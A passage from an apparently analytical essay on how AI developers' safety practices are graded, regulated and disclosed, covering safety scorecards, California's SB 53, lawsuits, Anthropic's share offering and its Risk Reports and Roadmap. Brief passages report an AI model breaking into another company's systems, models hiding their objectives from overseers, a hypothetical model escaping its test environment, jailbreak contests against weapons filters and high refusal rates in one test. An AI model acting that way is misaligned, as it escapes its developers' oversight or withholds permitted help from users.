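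OpenAI and Anthropic took the top two places on all three scorecards. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the scorecards were independent, because all three rely heavily on documents the companies wrote. The institute also borrowed its indicators for frameworks, and some of its evidence, from SaferAI, the nonprofit behind Stelling and colleagues' study.

The AI Safety Index's grade for current harms includes several public safety benchmarks, which outsiders can run, and Alibaba did better on them than the reviewers had expected. It got a C− in this category, while Meta, which discloses more, got a D− after criticism of its record on children's safety. Alibaba's F for risk assessment may therefore have a lot to do with how little it publishes about its testing.

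The Foundation Model Transparency Index avoids the ambiguity by grading only disclosure. Researchers at Stanford University score developers on 100 indicators of how open they are about what goes into a model, what it can do and how people use it. The average score rose between the first edition, in October 2023, and the second, in May 2024, but fell in the 2025 edition. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* also states that "frontier labs are disclosing less". Less disclosure could lower a company's grade on the other scorecards even if its safety practices stayed the same.

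### Objections to the graders

Mistral, the French developer that came last in the AI Safety Index, objected that the index's approach penalises open models. Mistral said its customers can download its models and build in whatever safety controls they need, Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

Mistral is partly right. One indicator covers whether a company stops people from removing a model's safeguards by training it further. Preventing this is close to impossible once anyone can download the weights. Benchmarks also test the model as Mistral released it, before a customer has added any controls. Anyone can examine an open model without the developer's permission, which makes it easier to check than a closed one, but a scorecard built mainly from company documents gives little credit for this.

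But openness explains only some of Mistral's grades. Alibaba and Z.ai also release open models, and both got a C− for current harms, while Mistral got an F. Mistral has also not published the safety framework it promised at Seoul. Meta published its own framework after releasing many open models, so releasing them doesn't prevent a company from writing one.

Critics can also question whether the graders are neutral. Axios noted that the Future of Life Institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic risks from AI, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, runs Encode, whose general counsel accused OpenAI of not following its own framework. The institute replies that it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and that they grade against absolute standards.

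The rubric partly builds in a preference for companies that share the panel's worries. One indicator gives credit to companies whose leaders speak publicly about catastrophic risks, and another gives credit for endorsing a statement that calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A developer could reject that statement and still test its models carefully. Such a preference would affect the ranking more than equal harshness toward every company, which would lower all the grades without changing their order and so can't explain why Mistral came last.

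The institute publishes its evidence but keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders can't work out whether leaving out one reviewer would change a company's grade. Stelling and colleagues were more open, publishing 780 separate scores with the passages and reasoning behind them. They also disclose in a footnote that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework, which came third. Anyone who suspects favouritism can reread G42's framework and challenge particular scores.

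Stelling and colleagues also admit that they checked only whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process is any good. A company could earn points for promising an outside audit and then hire an incompetent auditor. This invites gaming, much as the law school rankings did. The Future of Life Institute publishes advice on how each company can raise its future scores "with relatively modest effort". Some of the advice is easy to follow, such as publishing a whistleblower policy, but restoring the pause commitment, the institute's first recommendation to Anthropic, would be hard.

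### Who answers the survey

In July 2026, the five companies that answered the institute's voluntary survey all ranked above the four that didn't. Safer companies may be more willing to answer, but answering can also raise a company's grade. Meta and Google DeepMind, for instance, shared details in their answers of whistleblowing policies that they had not published.

Answering is also one of the ten indicators for information sharing. If all ten counted equally, going from an F to an A on that indicator would raise the overall score by about 0.07 (4 points, divided by ten indicators and six areas). That is more than enough to explain Z.ai's 0.01 lead over Alibaba, but far too little to explain the gap between Meta and xAI.

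Under the unraveling argument, everyone should treat a refusal to answer as the worst possible answer. The reviewers didn't go that far. Alibaba refused and still scored within 0.01 of a company that answered, so refusing seems to have lowered its score very little.

The survey had 35 questions, nearly half of them about whistleblowing, so a company could answer most of it in a few days without giving anything useful to a rival. Competition and secrecy are therefore weak explanations for refusing. Blame avoidance is a better explanation, but a company that expects a bad grade may also see no benefit in helping the graders, or may regard the institute as a campaign group that would give it a low grade whatever it wrote.

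xAI is the most interesting of the four, because it had returned the survey for earlier editions and stopped in the one where its grade fell to an F. It couldn't have been reacting to that grade, since the survey came first, though it may have seen it coming. But xAI had also missed deadlines that it set for itself, so the survey may just have gone unanswered.

Participation has grown overall. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that companies had little or no interest in taking part at first. Companies may be more willing to answer when they can choose what to say. Wang and colleagues report that in 2024, MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories of the White House commitments what they had done about each commitment, and all but Inflection replied.

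Companies may also prefer inspectors they have invited. In *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Ortutay (2026) mentions a report from that autumn by an "independent monitoring group". The group was METR, which Anthropic had invited to examine internal data and interview staff. METR estimated that the ability of Anthropic's models to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR studied only one company and gave it no grade, so the report wasn't a scorecard. But METR saw evidence that no scorecard maker has seen, and its finding was somewhat uncomfortable for a company that warns about the speed of AI progress.

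### Whether grades change what companies do

In its summary of the July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute says it wants to create "reputational pressure". Tegmark told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". He talks to people at these companies and may well know, but he runs the project and gave no example of a decision that had changed.

Meta looks like the best candidate for a developer that improved because of the institute's grades, though it might have done the same without them. It failed in the first edition, published a safety framework a few months later, and had risen to fourth place by July 2026. But several months before the institute first graded it, Meta had promised at Seoul to publish a framework by February 2025. The institute itself links the latest round of new and updated frameworks to approaching legal deadlines in the United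 States and Europe.

The institute could test its influence by publishing a random half of its recommendations to each company and holding back the rest until the next edition. If companies acted on the published half more often, the scorecard would be part of the reason for those changes.

The known reactions to SaferAI's grades are less encouraging. In July 2025, SaferAI released ratings based on the same 65 criteria, as Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported. When xAI published its finished framework the following month, it could have looked up which kinds of wording earned points. But it replaced "would" with "may" throughout its promises to share information with outsiders, and its score went down.

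## Conduct under legal duties: safety laws, lawsuits and share offerings

Since 1 January 2026, California has been able to fine a large developer that ignores its own safety framework, whereas a developer that ignores a scorecard loses very little. Laws like this help distinguish between the explanations for resistance, because they make precise promises legally riskier while competition and the need for secrecy stay much the same.

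### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, places its main duties on companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Each of them must:

- publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year;
- publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification;
- summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, and the role of outside evaluators, when it releases a new model;
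- send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months;
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

These companies also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether they follow their frameworks. Only the state's attorney general can sue over these duties, for up to $1 million per violation. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) put Anthropic's third-quarter 2026 revenue at $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes.

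New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Gallagher notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI imposes similar duties on the companies that sign it. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the AI Act, the law behind the code. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that such a company has to show regulators in some other way that it complies.

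| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as agreed in December 2025 | European Union: code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it | Give it to regulators and follow it |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, under the AI Act |
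| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

The European fines are by far the largest. For a company with annual revenue of $60 billion, a fine of 3 per cent would be $1.8 billion. Most leading Western developers signed the code anyway, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties and included measures that went far beyond the AI Act. xAI signed the chapter on safety and security but not those on transparency and copyright, and called the copyright rules an overreach.

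xAI therefore accepted the chapter under which regulators would examine how it handles catastrophic risk. A company mainly afraid of exposing its safety mistakes would have refused that chapter first. Meta's complaint fits legal exposure better, though any company can call a rule it dislikes uncertain. Mistral signed even though it had not published the framework it promised at Seoul. It may mind showing a framework to regulators less than showing one to the public, or it may simply take a law more seriously than a summit.

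### Honest mistakes and broken promises

SB 53 bans misleading statements but exempts any that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. It has no such exemption for a company that fails to follow its own framework.

Suppose Larkmoor's framework promises that experts will attack each new model for 200 hours before release. If they stop after 150 hours, Larkmoor has violated the law. If it had promised only "appropriate" testing, the attorney general would struggle to prove a violation. Suppose instead that Larkmoor completes its tests, reports that the model is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon, and turns out to be wrong. If the report was honest and reasonable, the law excuses the error.

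A company that cared only about this law would therefore publish candid assessments of its models and make vague promises about its conduct. Leaders who feared blame would want to be vague about both, because a record would expose a wrong assessment. In 2026, Anthropic added regular risk reports to its policy and loosened its promises about pausing. This is some evidence that legal exposure, more than fear of blame, shaped the policy, although competition could explain the looser promises equally well.

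The law also addresses the objection about secrecy. A company may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but it must describe the kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

Other provisions make it harder for leaders to avoid knowing about problems, or to claim later that nobody raised them. A large developer must let safety staff report dangers anonymously inside the company, and must show those reports to its officers and directors at least once a quarter. It doesn't have to show a report to an officer or director who is accused in it.

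The public will see much less than the directors do. California exempts incident reports, summaries of internal risks and employees' reports to the state from its public records law. From January 2027, the state will publish a yearly report on incidents, but the information in it will be anonymised and combined. As with the aviation reports that NASA collects, readers may learn what went wrong without learning which company was responsible.

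Many incidents won't be reported to the state, because SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. So when an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI probably had no duty to report it. The main exception to the death-or-injury requirement is for a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

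### How the audits disappeared

California has twice come close to requiring outside audits. In 2024, its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers hire an auditor every year from 2026 and publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, including an end to the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. After some amendments, it concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

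SB 1047 had many provisions besides audits, such as a requirement that developers be able to shut down their models, so a company's opposition to the bill is weak evidence of what it thought of audits.

SB 53 gives a cleaner comparison because legislators removed its audit requirement and passed the rest. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), which tracks the bill's versions, includes the deleted text. From 2030, an independent auditor would have checked each year whether a large developer had substantially complied with its own safety protocol. The auditor would have sent the attorney general a high-level summary, exempt from the public records law. As enacted, the law only requires a developer to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing a model.

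Legislators weakened the bill in other ways too. An earlier version required a company to describe its testing procedures "in specific detail", whereas the final one requires it to describe how it "approaches" a list of subjects. An analysis prepared for the California Legislature adds that amendments:

- cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million;
- made companies' assessments of internal risks confidential;
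- limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm;
- removed contractors from the protections for whistleblowers.

Competition and secrecy don't explain the deletion of the audit requirement well. It would have applied to every large developer, it was more than four years away, and the findings would have gone to the attorney general in confidence. Legal exposure is a better explanation, because an auditor's finding of "substantial noncompliance" would have given the attorney general most of what they needed to bring a case. Fear of blame could also explain it, as could a real fault in the proposal. There were few qualified auditors and no settled standards, though a 2030 start date left time to fix both.

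However, the successive drafts don't reveal who asked for each deletion. Legislators may have removed the audits themselves to avoid another veto.

The companies' public positions on SB 53 are better documented. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill that September, saying it had considered the lessons of SB 1047. OpenAI had asked Newsom in August to treat companies as compliant with California's rules if they had signed the European code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law is narrower than OpenAI's request and lets the state accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule if that rule is at least as strict. Two business groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill.

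Anthropic's support for the law is what we would expect from a company that objects to burdens its rivals avoid. It already published a framework and detailed system cards, so the law added little to its own burden and forced others to catch up. Anthropic (2026) went further in June 2026, proposing that governments require developers to engage external evaluators.

### Two documents at Anthropic

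Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control over them. Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside the framework on a voluntary basis.

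Gallagher alleges that Anthropic had a detailed policy ready and chose not to submit it under the law. Anthropic instead wrote a much less detailed document that sorts risks into levels without committing the company to particular safeguards at each level. Gallagher expects that Anthropic would pass any audit against the new framework because the company designed it to be easy to satisfy.

Anthropic explains that its voluntary policy describes what it thinks best practice should be, even where that goes beyond or differs from the law. A sensible argument for keeping such a policy separate from a company's legal framework is that the company might otherwise stop admitting small lapses or making ambitious promises. In 2024, for example, Anthropic admitted that it had finished some tests three days late. If the policy had been its legal framework and SB 53 had been in force, Anthropic would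 have been admitting a violation.

But a company could use that argument to justify leaving any demanding promise out of its legal framework. Anthropic had also praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies' transparency practices "can't be abandoned quietly later" as competition intensifies. Two months later, it dropped its pause commitment. The law didn't protect that commitment because Anthropic had made it only in its voluntary policy.

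The separation probably made little difference to that decision. SB 53 lets a company change its legal framework as long as it publishes a justification, and Anthropic published a long one anyway. The separation matters more between revisions, when California can punish a broken promise in the compliance framework but not one in the voluntary policy. Even then, the ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, so on a plain reading Anthropic can't claim to have kept a voluntary promise that it broke.

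Legal exposure explains this arrangement better than blame avoidance does. Leaders who feared embarrassment would have had little reason to keep the detailed policy public, since critics can still quote it against them.

### The accusation against OpenAI

In February 2026, about six weeks after SB 53 took effect, The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the disputed misalignment safeguards. OpenAI told Fortune it was confident that it had complied. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

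A judge might take OpenAI's defence that its framework was ambiguous more seriously than its critics did. Courts often read an unclear contract term against whoever wrote it, which would hurt OpenAI, but they are usually more reluctant to impose a penalty for breaking an unclear rule. Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to settle such a question before a model's release.

OpenAI could also face a charge of misleading the public. According to Gallagher, OpenAI wrote in the system card's introduction that it was "activating associated safeguards", and conceded only on page 29 that its measures might not seem to meet the framework's standard. The concession weakens that charge, because a company trying to deceive its readers would have left it out.

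The accusation relied almost entirely on OpenAI's own disclosures. Critics would have had much more trouble making their case if the system card hadn't mentioned the ambiguity. A cautious lawyer might well advise OpenAI to leave out such notes in future, even if nobody at the company minded being embarrassed.

### How a written warning becomes evidence

A fine of $1 million is a small part of a developer's legal risk. If an AI system caused a disaster, the victims could sue for far more, and a court would ask whether the developer should have foreseen the harm. During discovery, each side in a lawsuit has to hand over relevant documents. *Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on responsibility for AI systems, notes that courts routinely use manufacturers' own risk assessments as evidence of which hazards they knew about. In one case, oil companies' internal documents about contamination helped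 establish that the damage was foreseeable.

A company can be liable for harm even if it couldn't foresee exactly how the harm would happen. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) illustrates this with a Mississippi case from 1949. A young worker was cleaning a machine with petrol in a room with a lit gas heater. A rat ran out from under the machine with petrol on its fur, caught fire at the heater and ran back, causing a fatal explosion. The employer was liable because anyone could have predicted that petrol near a flame might explode, even without foreseeing the rat. By the same reasoning, a developer that knows its models sometimes behave erratically may be liable for an accident that nobody had imagined.

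American courts also weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it might have prevented. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 ruling that a tugboat without a working radio fell short of reasonable care. Most tugs had no radio, but the court reasoned that one was cheap compared with the lost cargo. Judges later expressed this reasoning as a formula in which a company is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size.

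Suppose a filter costing $2 million would prevent an accident costing $500 million. If Larkmoor's forecast log puts the chance of the accident at 1 per cent, the expected harm is $5 million, and leaving out the filter looks negligent. At 0.1 per cent, the expected harm is $500,000, and the log supports Larkmoor's decision to leave the filter out.

A forecast log can hurt a company in court for a different reason than it hurts a leader's reputation. Suppose Larkmoor's chief scientist logs the probability that a new model will escape its test environment. Larkmoor adds no safeguards, and the model escapes and does damage.

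| Logged probability of escape | Brier score (lower is better) | Effect in a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | Very damaging, because Larkmoor expected the escape |
| 30% | 0.49 | Damaging, because Larkmoor knew the risk was serious |
| 1% | 0.98 | Some protection, if the estimate was reasonable |

In a lawsuit, the warnings that turned out to be right do a company the most harm, so fear of lawsuits gives its leaders a reason to hide them. Fear of blame instead gives leaders a reason to hide forecasts that turned out to be wrong. If a developer's unpublished forecasts ever come to light, we could get good evidence of which fear mattered more by checking whether it mostly withheld the right ones or the wrong ones.

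Companies can also keep a record but limit who sees it. If a company's lawyers commission a safety test to help them give legal advice, the result may stay out of court. A developer that routinely arranged its tests this way would be showing concern about lawsuits, since executives who didn't want to know the result would do better to skip the test.

### Why a good record can be a defence

Kierans and colleagues argue that careful documentation lowers a responsible developer's liability. In the example above, the log hurts Larkmoor mainly because it did nothing about the risk. If Larkmoor had logged a 30 per cent risk and then added strong safeguards, the same entry would show that it had taken the danger seriously. Kierans and colleagues cite research by Debra Decker and Kathryn Rauhut, who consulted judges, lawyers and insurers about nuclear security and found that thorough records of how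 a company manages risk can reduce its liability and make insurance easier to get.

That evidence comes from the nuclear industry, which is unusual because American law caps what companies can owe after an accident. An awkward document can therefore do them only limited damage. AI developers have no such cap, so their lawyers would worry more about a single bad memo.

Avoiding records also carries legal risk, because courts ask what a company should have known as well as what it knew. Kierans and colleagues add that voluntary standards can influence what a court considers reasonable. In its guidance, the US government's standards agency suggests that developers of generative AI have a plan for halting a system that poses unacceptable risks. Kierans and colleagues conclude that developers without such a plan are probably already breaching a duty of care. That goes too far, since a court might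 give little weight to guidance that the agency calls voluntary. But because of that guidance, a developer that drops a pause commitment may still face legal risk if it fails to pause.

On this reasoning, a company should want good records if it expects to act on its findings and no records if it expects to ignore them. Most companies probably don't know in advance which they will do, and their lawyers' job is to plan for the possibility that the findings will be ignored.

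### Executives' warnings in court

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the AI division of SpaceX, which now includes xAI, in a San Francisco court. They asked a judge to stop the companies from developing more advanced models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on statements by the companies' leaders. It quotes Sam Altman's 2015 prediction that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world", Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that things will go "really, really badly", and Elon Musk's comparison of AI development to "summoning the demon". The plaintiffs agree with these warnings, saying that the defendants "are not wrong".

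A day later, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). The plaintiffs want an order to freeze frontier AI rather than compensation for an accident, so the case may never test how a jury would treat a risk assessment.

The lawsuit shows that lawyers will use executives' forecasts against them. But the plaintiffs used Musk's remark about a demon, which gives no date or probability and cannot be proved wrong, as readily as Amodei's numerical estimate. They needed to show that the leaders knew about the danger, and a vague warning is almost as good evidence of that as a precise one. Legal exposure therefore gives executives a reason to stop warning the public altogether. It gives them less reason to object to legible forecasts in particular, unless a precise estimate shows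 that a specific precaution was worth taking.

The leaders had also issued such warnings for more than ten years, and some were still doing so in 2026. They either didn't expect lawsuits like this one or thought the warnings were worth the risk.

### What Anthropic told investors

A company preparing to sell shares to the public has a strong legal reason to describe its own dangers. Anthropic (2026) submitted a confidential draft of its registration statement (S-1) to the Securities and Exchange Commission on 1 June, and the public version appeared on 26 October. The public version's risk section ran to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*.

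*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. It disclosed that its models do a growing share of its safety research and have become better at hiding their objectives, so the company's ability to measure whether they are aligned with its intentions "may decline".

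That last warning matters for track records because, if Anthropic becomes less able to tell how well its models are aligned, its published safety assessments will become less reliable, however honestly it writes them.

In their complaint, the nonprofits quoted Anthropic's warning about insurance from a version of the S-1 that the company had filed two days earlier. The warning protects Anthropic from shareholders' claims that they weren't told of the risk, but it also helps anyone trying to show that the company knew its products were dangerous.

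Securities law gives a company selling shares a strong reason to disclose risks, because leaving one out is much more dangerous for it than listing one that never happens. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if a registration statement misstates an important fact or leaves out one that they needed to avoid being misled. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. The directors and the executives who signed the statement may also have to pay, unless they can show that they took reasonable care.

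The warnings in Anthropic's S-1 describe what "could" or "may" happen, which makes them nearly impossible to contradict, so their length is weak evidence of candour. They otherwise meet most of the criteria for a legible track record, since the S-1 is public, dated, permanent and signed by the company's leaders. Courts can still treat "could" or "may" as misleading if the event has already happened, which gives a company a reason to disclose past incidents plainly.

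By contrast, the law discourages specific promises. Courts often treat a general claim, such as being committed to safety, as too vague to mislead an investor, but a claim to have tested every model before release is specific enough to be false. American rules protect many forecasts by listed companies if the forecasts carry suitable warnings, but not forecasts made in an initial share offering. So a company about to go public has good legal reasons to describe dangers thoroughly and to avoid committing to specific responses.

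Mowshowitz's reading of the S-1 largely fits that description. He thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety, while trying to sound like a normal company. Reporters, who were comparing Anthropic with other companies selling shares, found the filing's warnings extraordinary. Mowshowitz was comparing the filing with what Anthropic says elsewhere.

Speaking candidly about safety can also provoke a political backlash. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that Anthropic had warned investors that its public positions had drawn criticism from influential political figures and could bring investigations or selective enforcement. A leader with no mistakes to hide and no lawsuit to fear could still say less to avoid such a backlash. Anthropic, however, told investors that it expected to keep speaking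 out.

New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, who helps oversee the city's pension funds, wanted more than disclosure. He urged Anthropic to postpone the offering until it had resolved concerns about its governance, its safety and the pace of its development, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*. Anthropic went ahead on 19 November and raised more than $81 billion, Hiscott and Hendrycks reported, so investors as a group evidently didn't insist on those conditions.

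They will also have limited power to impose conditions later. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reported Anthropic's warning that shareholders may find it difficult to replace its directors and managers. Mowshowitz expects the founders to keep control as long as enough of them stay. According to experts interviewed for Ortutay's (2026) *Anthropic IPO tests AI safety promises as profits loom*, the company has wide leeway in how it measures whether it benefits society. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act now requires its chief executive to certify its financial reports, but no equivalent rule requires anyone to certify that its models are safe.

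## Records that AI developers publish about themselves

Several AI developers, Anthropic most often, have admitted to failures that nobody outside the company had noticed, so developers do not avoid every record that could embarrass them. How much these admissions count against the claim that developers resist legible track records depends on what the company would have lost by keeping quiet and on who set the standard it failed to meet.

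### Four lapses that outsiders had missed

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy and listed four shortfalls. Besides the late tests and the missing sixfold buffer, it admitted that it had replaced the tasks it used to test a model's autonomy without updating the policy, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's best performance.

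One such technique is to let the model try several times and count its best attempt. If a Larkmoor model completes a dangerous task in 10 per cent of single attempts, the chance that it succeeds at least once in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. A tester who allows only one attempt could easily conclude that the model can't do the task, though a user who kept trying would soon succeed. This lapse could have mattered much more than a three-day delay, though Anthropic thought it was unlikely to have badly underestimated its models.

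Outsiders could hardly have found any of the four shortfalls, because they couldn't see when or how Anthropic ran its tests, so the list is good evidence against the simplest version of the claim. But Anthropic published the list on the day its second policy took effect, and it responded to three of the shortfalls by changing or clarifying the rule. It promised to change its practice only for the fourth, the missing techniques. The two lessons it drew were that it should track compliance better and that its policy needed more flexibility. The admissions therefore helped to justify a looser policy, and Anthropic didn't say who had made the mistakes.

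### Having to explain a change

When Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it published a report explaining why it thought they met its standard. Karnofsky recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that when colleagues later wanted to exempt a customer from the filters or change how the filters worked, people often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update to the report. He thought this discouraged changes that would increase risk, without ruling out any particular one.

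He gives no example of a change that staff abandoned for this reason, and he was defending a new policy that relies on similar reports. But if he is right, a published record can restrain a company even when nobody outside checks it closely, and leaders who want fewer constraints have a reason to dislike such records. Anthropic nevertheless extended the practice in February 2026, when it began requiring Risk Reports covering all its models, including those it uses only internally.

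Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) says that severe hidden misalignment affecting a model's behaviour in general is "very unlikely", and that if a model did have it, safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. These phrases have the problem Sherman Kent identified with verbal probabilities, because without numbers readers cannot tell how much risk Anthropic is accepting. If the first phrase means 5 per cent and the second 60 per cent, the remaining risk is 0.05 × 0.4, or 2 per cent. If they mean 1 per cent and 80 per cent, it is 0.2 per cent, ten times lower.

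Anthropic also lists ways its assessment could be wrong, such as models recognising tests more often than it believes. It includes Claude's review of the assessment, which may catch errors, but Claude is not an independent reviewer because it is Anthropic's own model.

Anthropic removes details about its training methods and the organisations it works with before publishing a report. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review and must approve the reviewer, who Anthropic says should be "expert, experienced, credible, candid and disinterested". This gives someone other than the company's managers a say in who checks their work, but the company still makes most of the judgements. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complained that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for safety and then decides for itself what counts as one.

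Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Amodei conceding that although Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

### Declaring a threshold crossed

Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic told prospective investors it "may imminently meet" its AI research threshold, which concerns AI doubling the pace of AI progress. On 9 November 2026, the company wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it told prospective investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Its old policy would have made that conclusion very burdensome.

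Karnofsky had predicted that honest findings would be easier to make once an unwelcome finding no longer forced the company to stop, and this finding looks like an example. But Anthropic was about to sell shares, and investors can sue over omitted facts, so securities law may have done as much as the new policy to prompt the disclosure. The finding could also have appealed to investors, since a company whose models speed up its own research may pull ahead of its rivals.

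### Goals met, moved and retired

Anthropic keeps a public Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists safety goals with target dates and logs every change with its date (Anthropic, 2026). It also archives the original wording of former goals, so readers can compare what the company promised with what it reported.

| Goal | Target date | What Anthropic reported |
|---|---|---|
| Write an internal report on retaining customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March |
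| Choose and start ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Two projects chosen and begun by 2 April |
| Publish policy proposals | 1 July 2026 | Counted as met by 8 July |
| Finish the first phase of a mock high-security workplace | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | Broadly achieved |
| Build a prototype that traces outputs to a particular set of model weights | 30 September 2026 | Achieved |
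| Check training and behaviour against Claude's constitution | 1 October 2026 | Partly achieved, then retired on 19 October |
| Match or beat outside hunters at finding jailbreaks | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October 2026 |

The best evidence is for the jailbreak goal. Anthropic compared an automated system with outsiders who had competed for rewards to defeat the company's biological weapons filters. The comparison used eight questions and three generations of filters. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took a day or two, while the contests had taken weeks or months. Anthropic had defined success in advance, but it also ran the comparison and judged the result.

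It postponed the high-security workplace ten days before the deadline, saying it wanted the staff to do more urgent security work. In its October report on the project, it said it had not focused on physical security, which had been part of the original idea. Both explanations are plausible, and outsiders could see the postponement before the original deadline passed.

Under its constitution goal, Anthropic had promised to check a sample of its training data against the constitution, which describes how Claude should behave, and to test thoroughly whether its arguments for a model's alignment held up. It stopped the routine data checks because they found nothing that its existing reviews had missed. It tested the arguments less extensively than it had intended, and gave no reason. Since Anthropic retired the goal, its Roadmap has had no alignment goal with a target date, though the company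 still promises to publish updates to the constitution within 90 days of deploying a model trained on them. Anthropic says it is considering which alignment goals would work best. A leader avoiding blame might also have retired the goal, but probably would not have recorded the shortfall.

The Roadmap includes rough forecasts. Anthropic was "highly confident" of finishing the data report and had "moderate confidence" about jailbreaks. If those phrases mean 90 and 60 per cent, the forecasts get Brier scores of 0.01 and 0.16. Anthropic also had high confidence in most of its planned alignment assessments, apparently including the tests of its arguments. That forecast scores 0.01 if a less thorough test counts as success and 0.81 if it doesn't. The Roadmap would be close to a forecast log if it gave numerical probabilities and defined success more strictly.

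Anthropic describes the goals as "not hard commitments". According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company says that falling short would "reflect poorly" on it. The penalty for missing a goal is therefore embarrassment, which falls on the company because the public version doesn't name an owner for any goal. All full-time employees can read the unredacted version, so they may know whom to hold responsible.

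Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) is a newer record, and it makes it harder to show that the company has missed its goals. Anthropic plans to publish the report every year and uses it to assess progress toward its charter, under headings such as "AI's benefits are shared by everyone". The company's president, Daniela Amodei, writes that she wouldn't expect anyone to take that progress on faith. But no date or measurement could settle whether a company has met a goal that broad, and Anthropic decides what success means. The Trust adds its own commentary at the end.

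### Letting a rival run the tests

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models, and each published its findings in August. The companies relaxed some of their outer safeguards so that the testers could see how the models themselves behaved.

Each company reported both strengths and weaknesses in the other's models. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, were overall at least as well aligned as its own models, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models were good at following the right instructions when instructions conflicted, but did worse than o3 and o4-mini on some jailbreak tests. The Claude models also refused up to 70 per cent of questions in a test of whether they made up facts, which reduced their errors but made them less useful.

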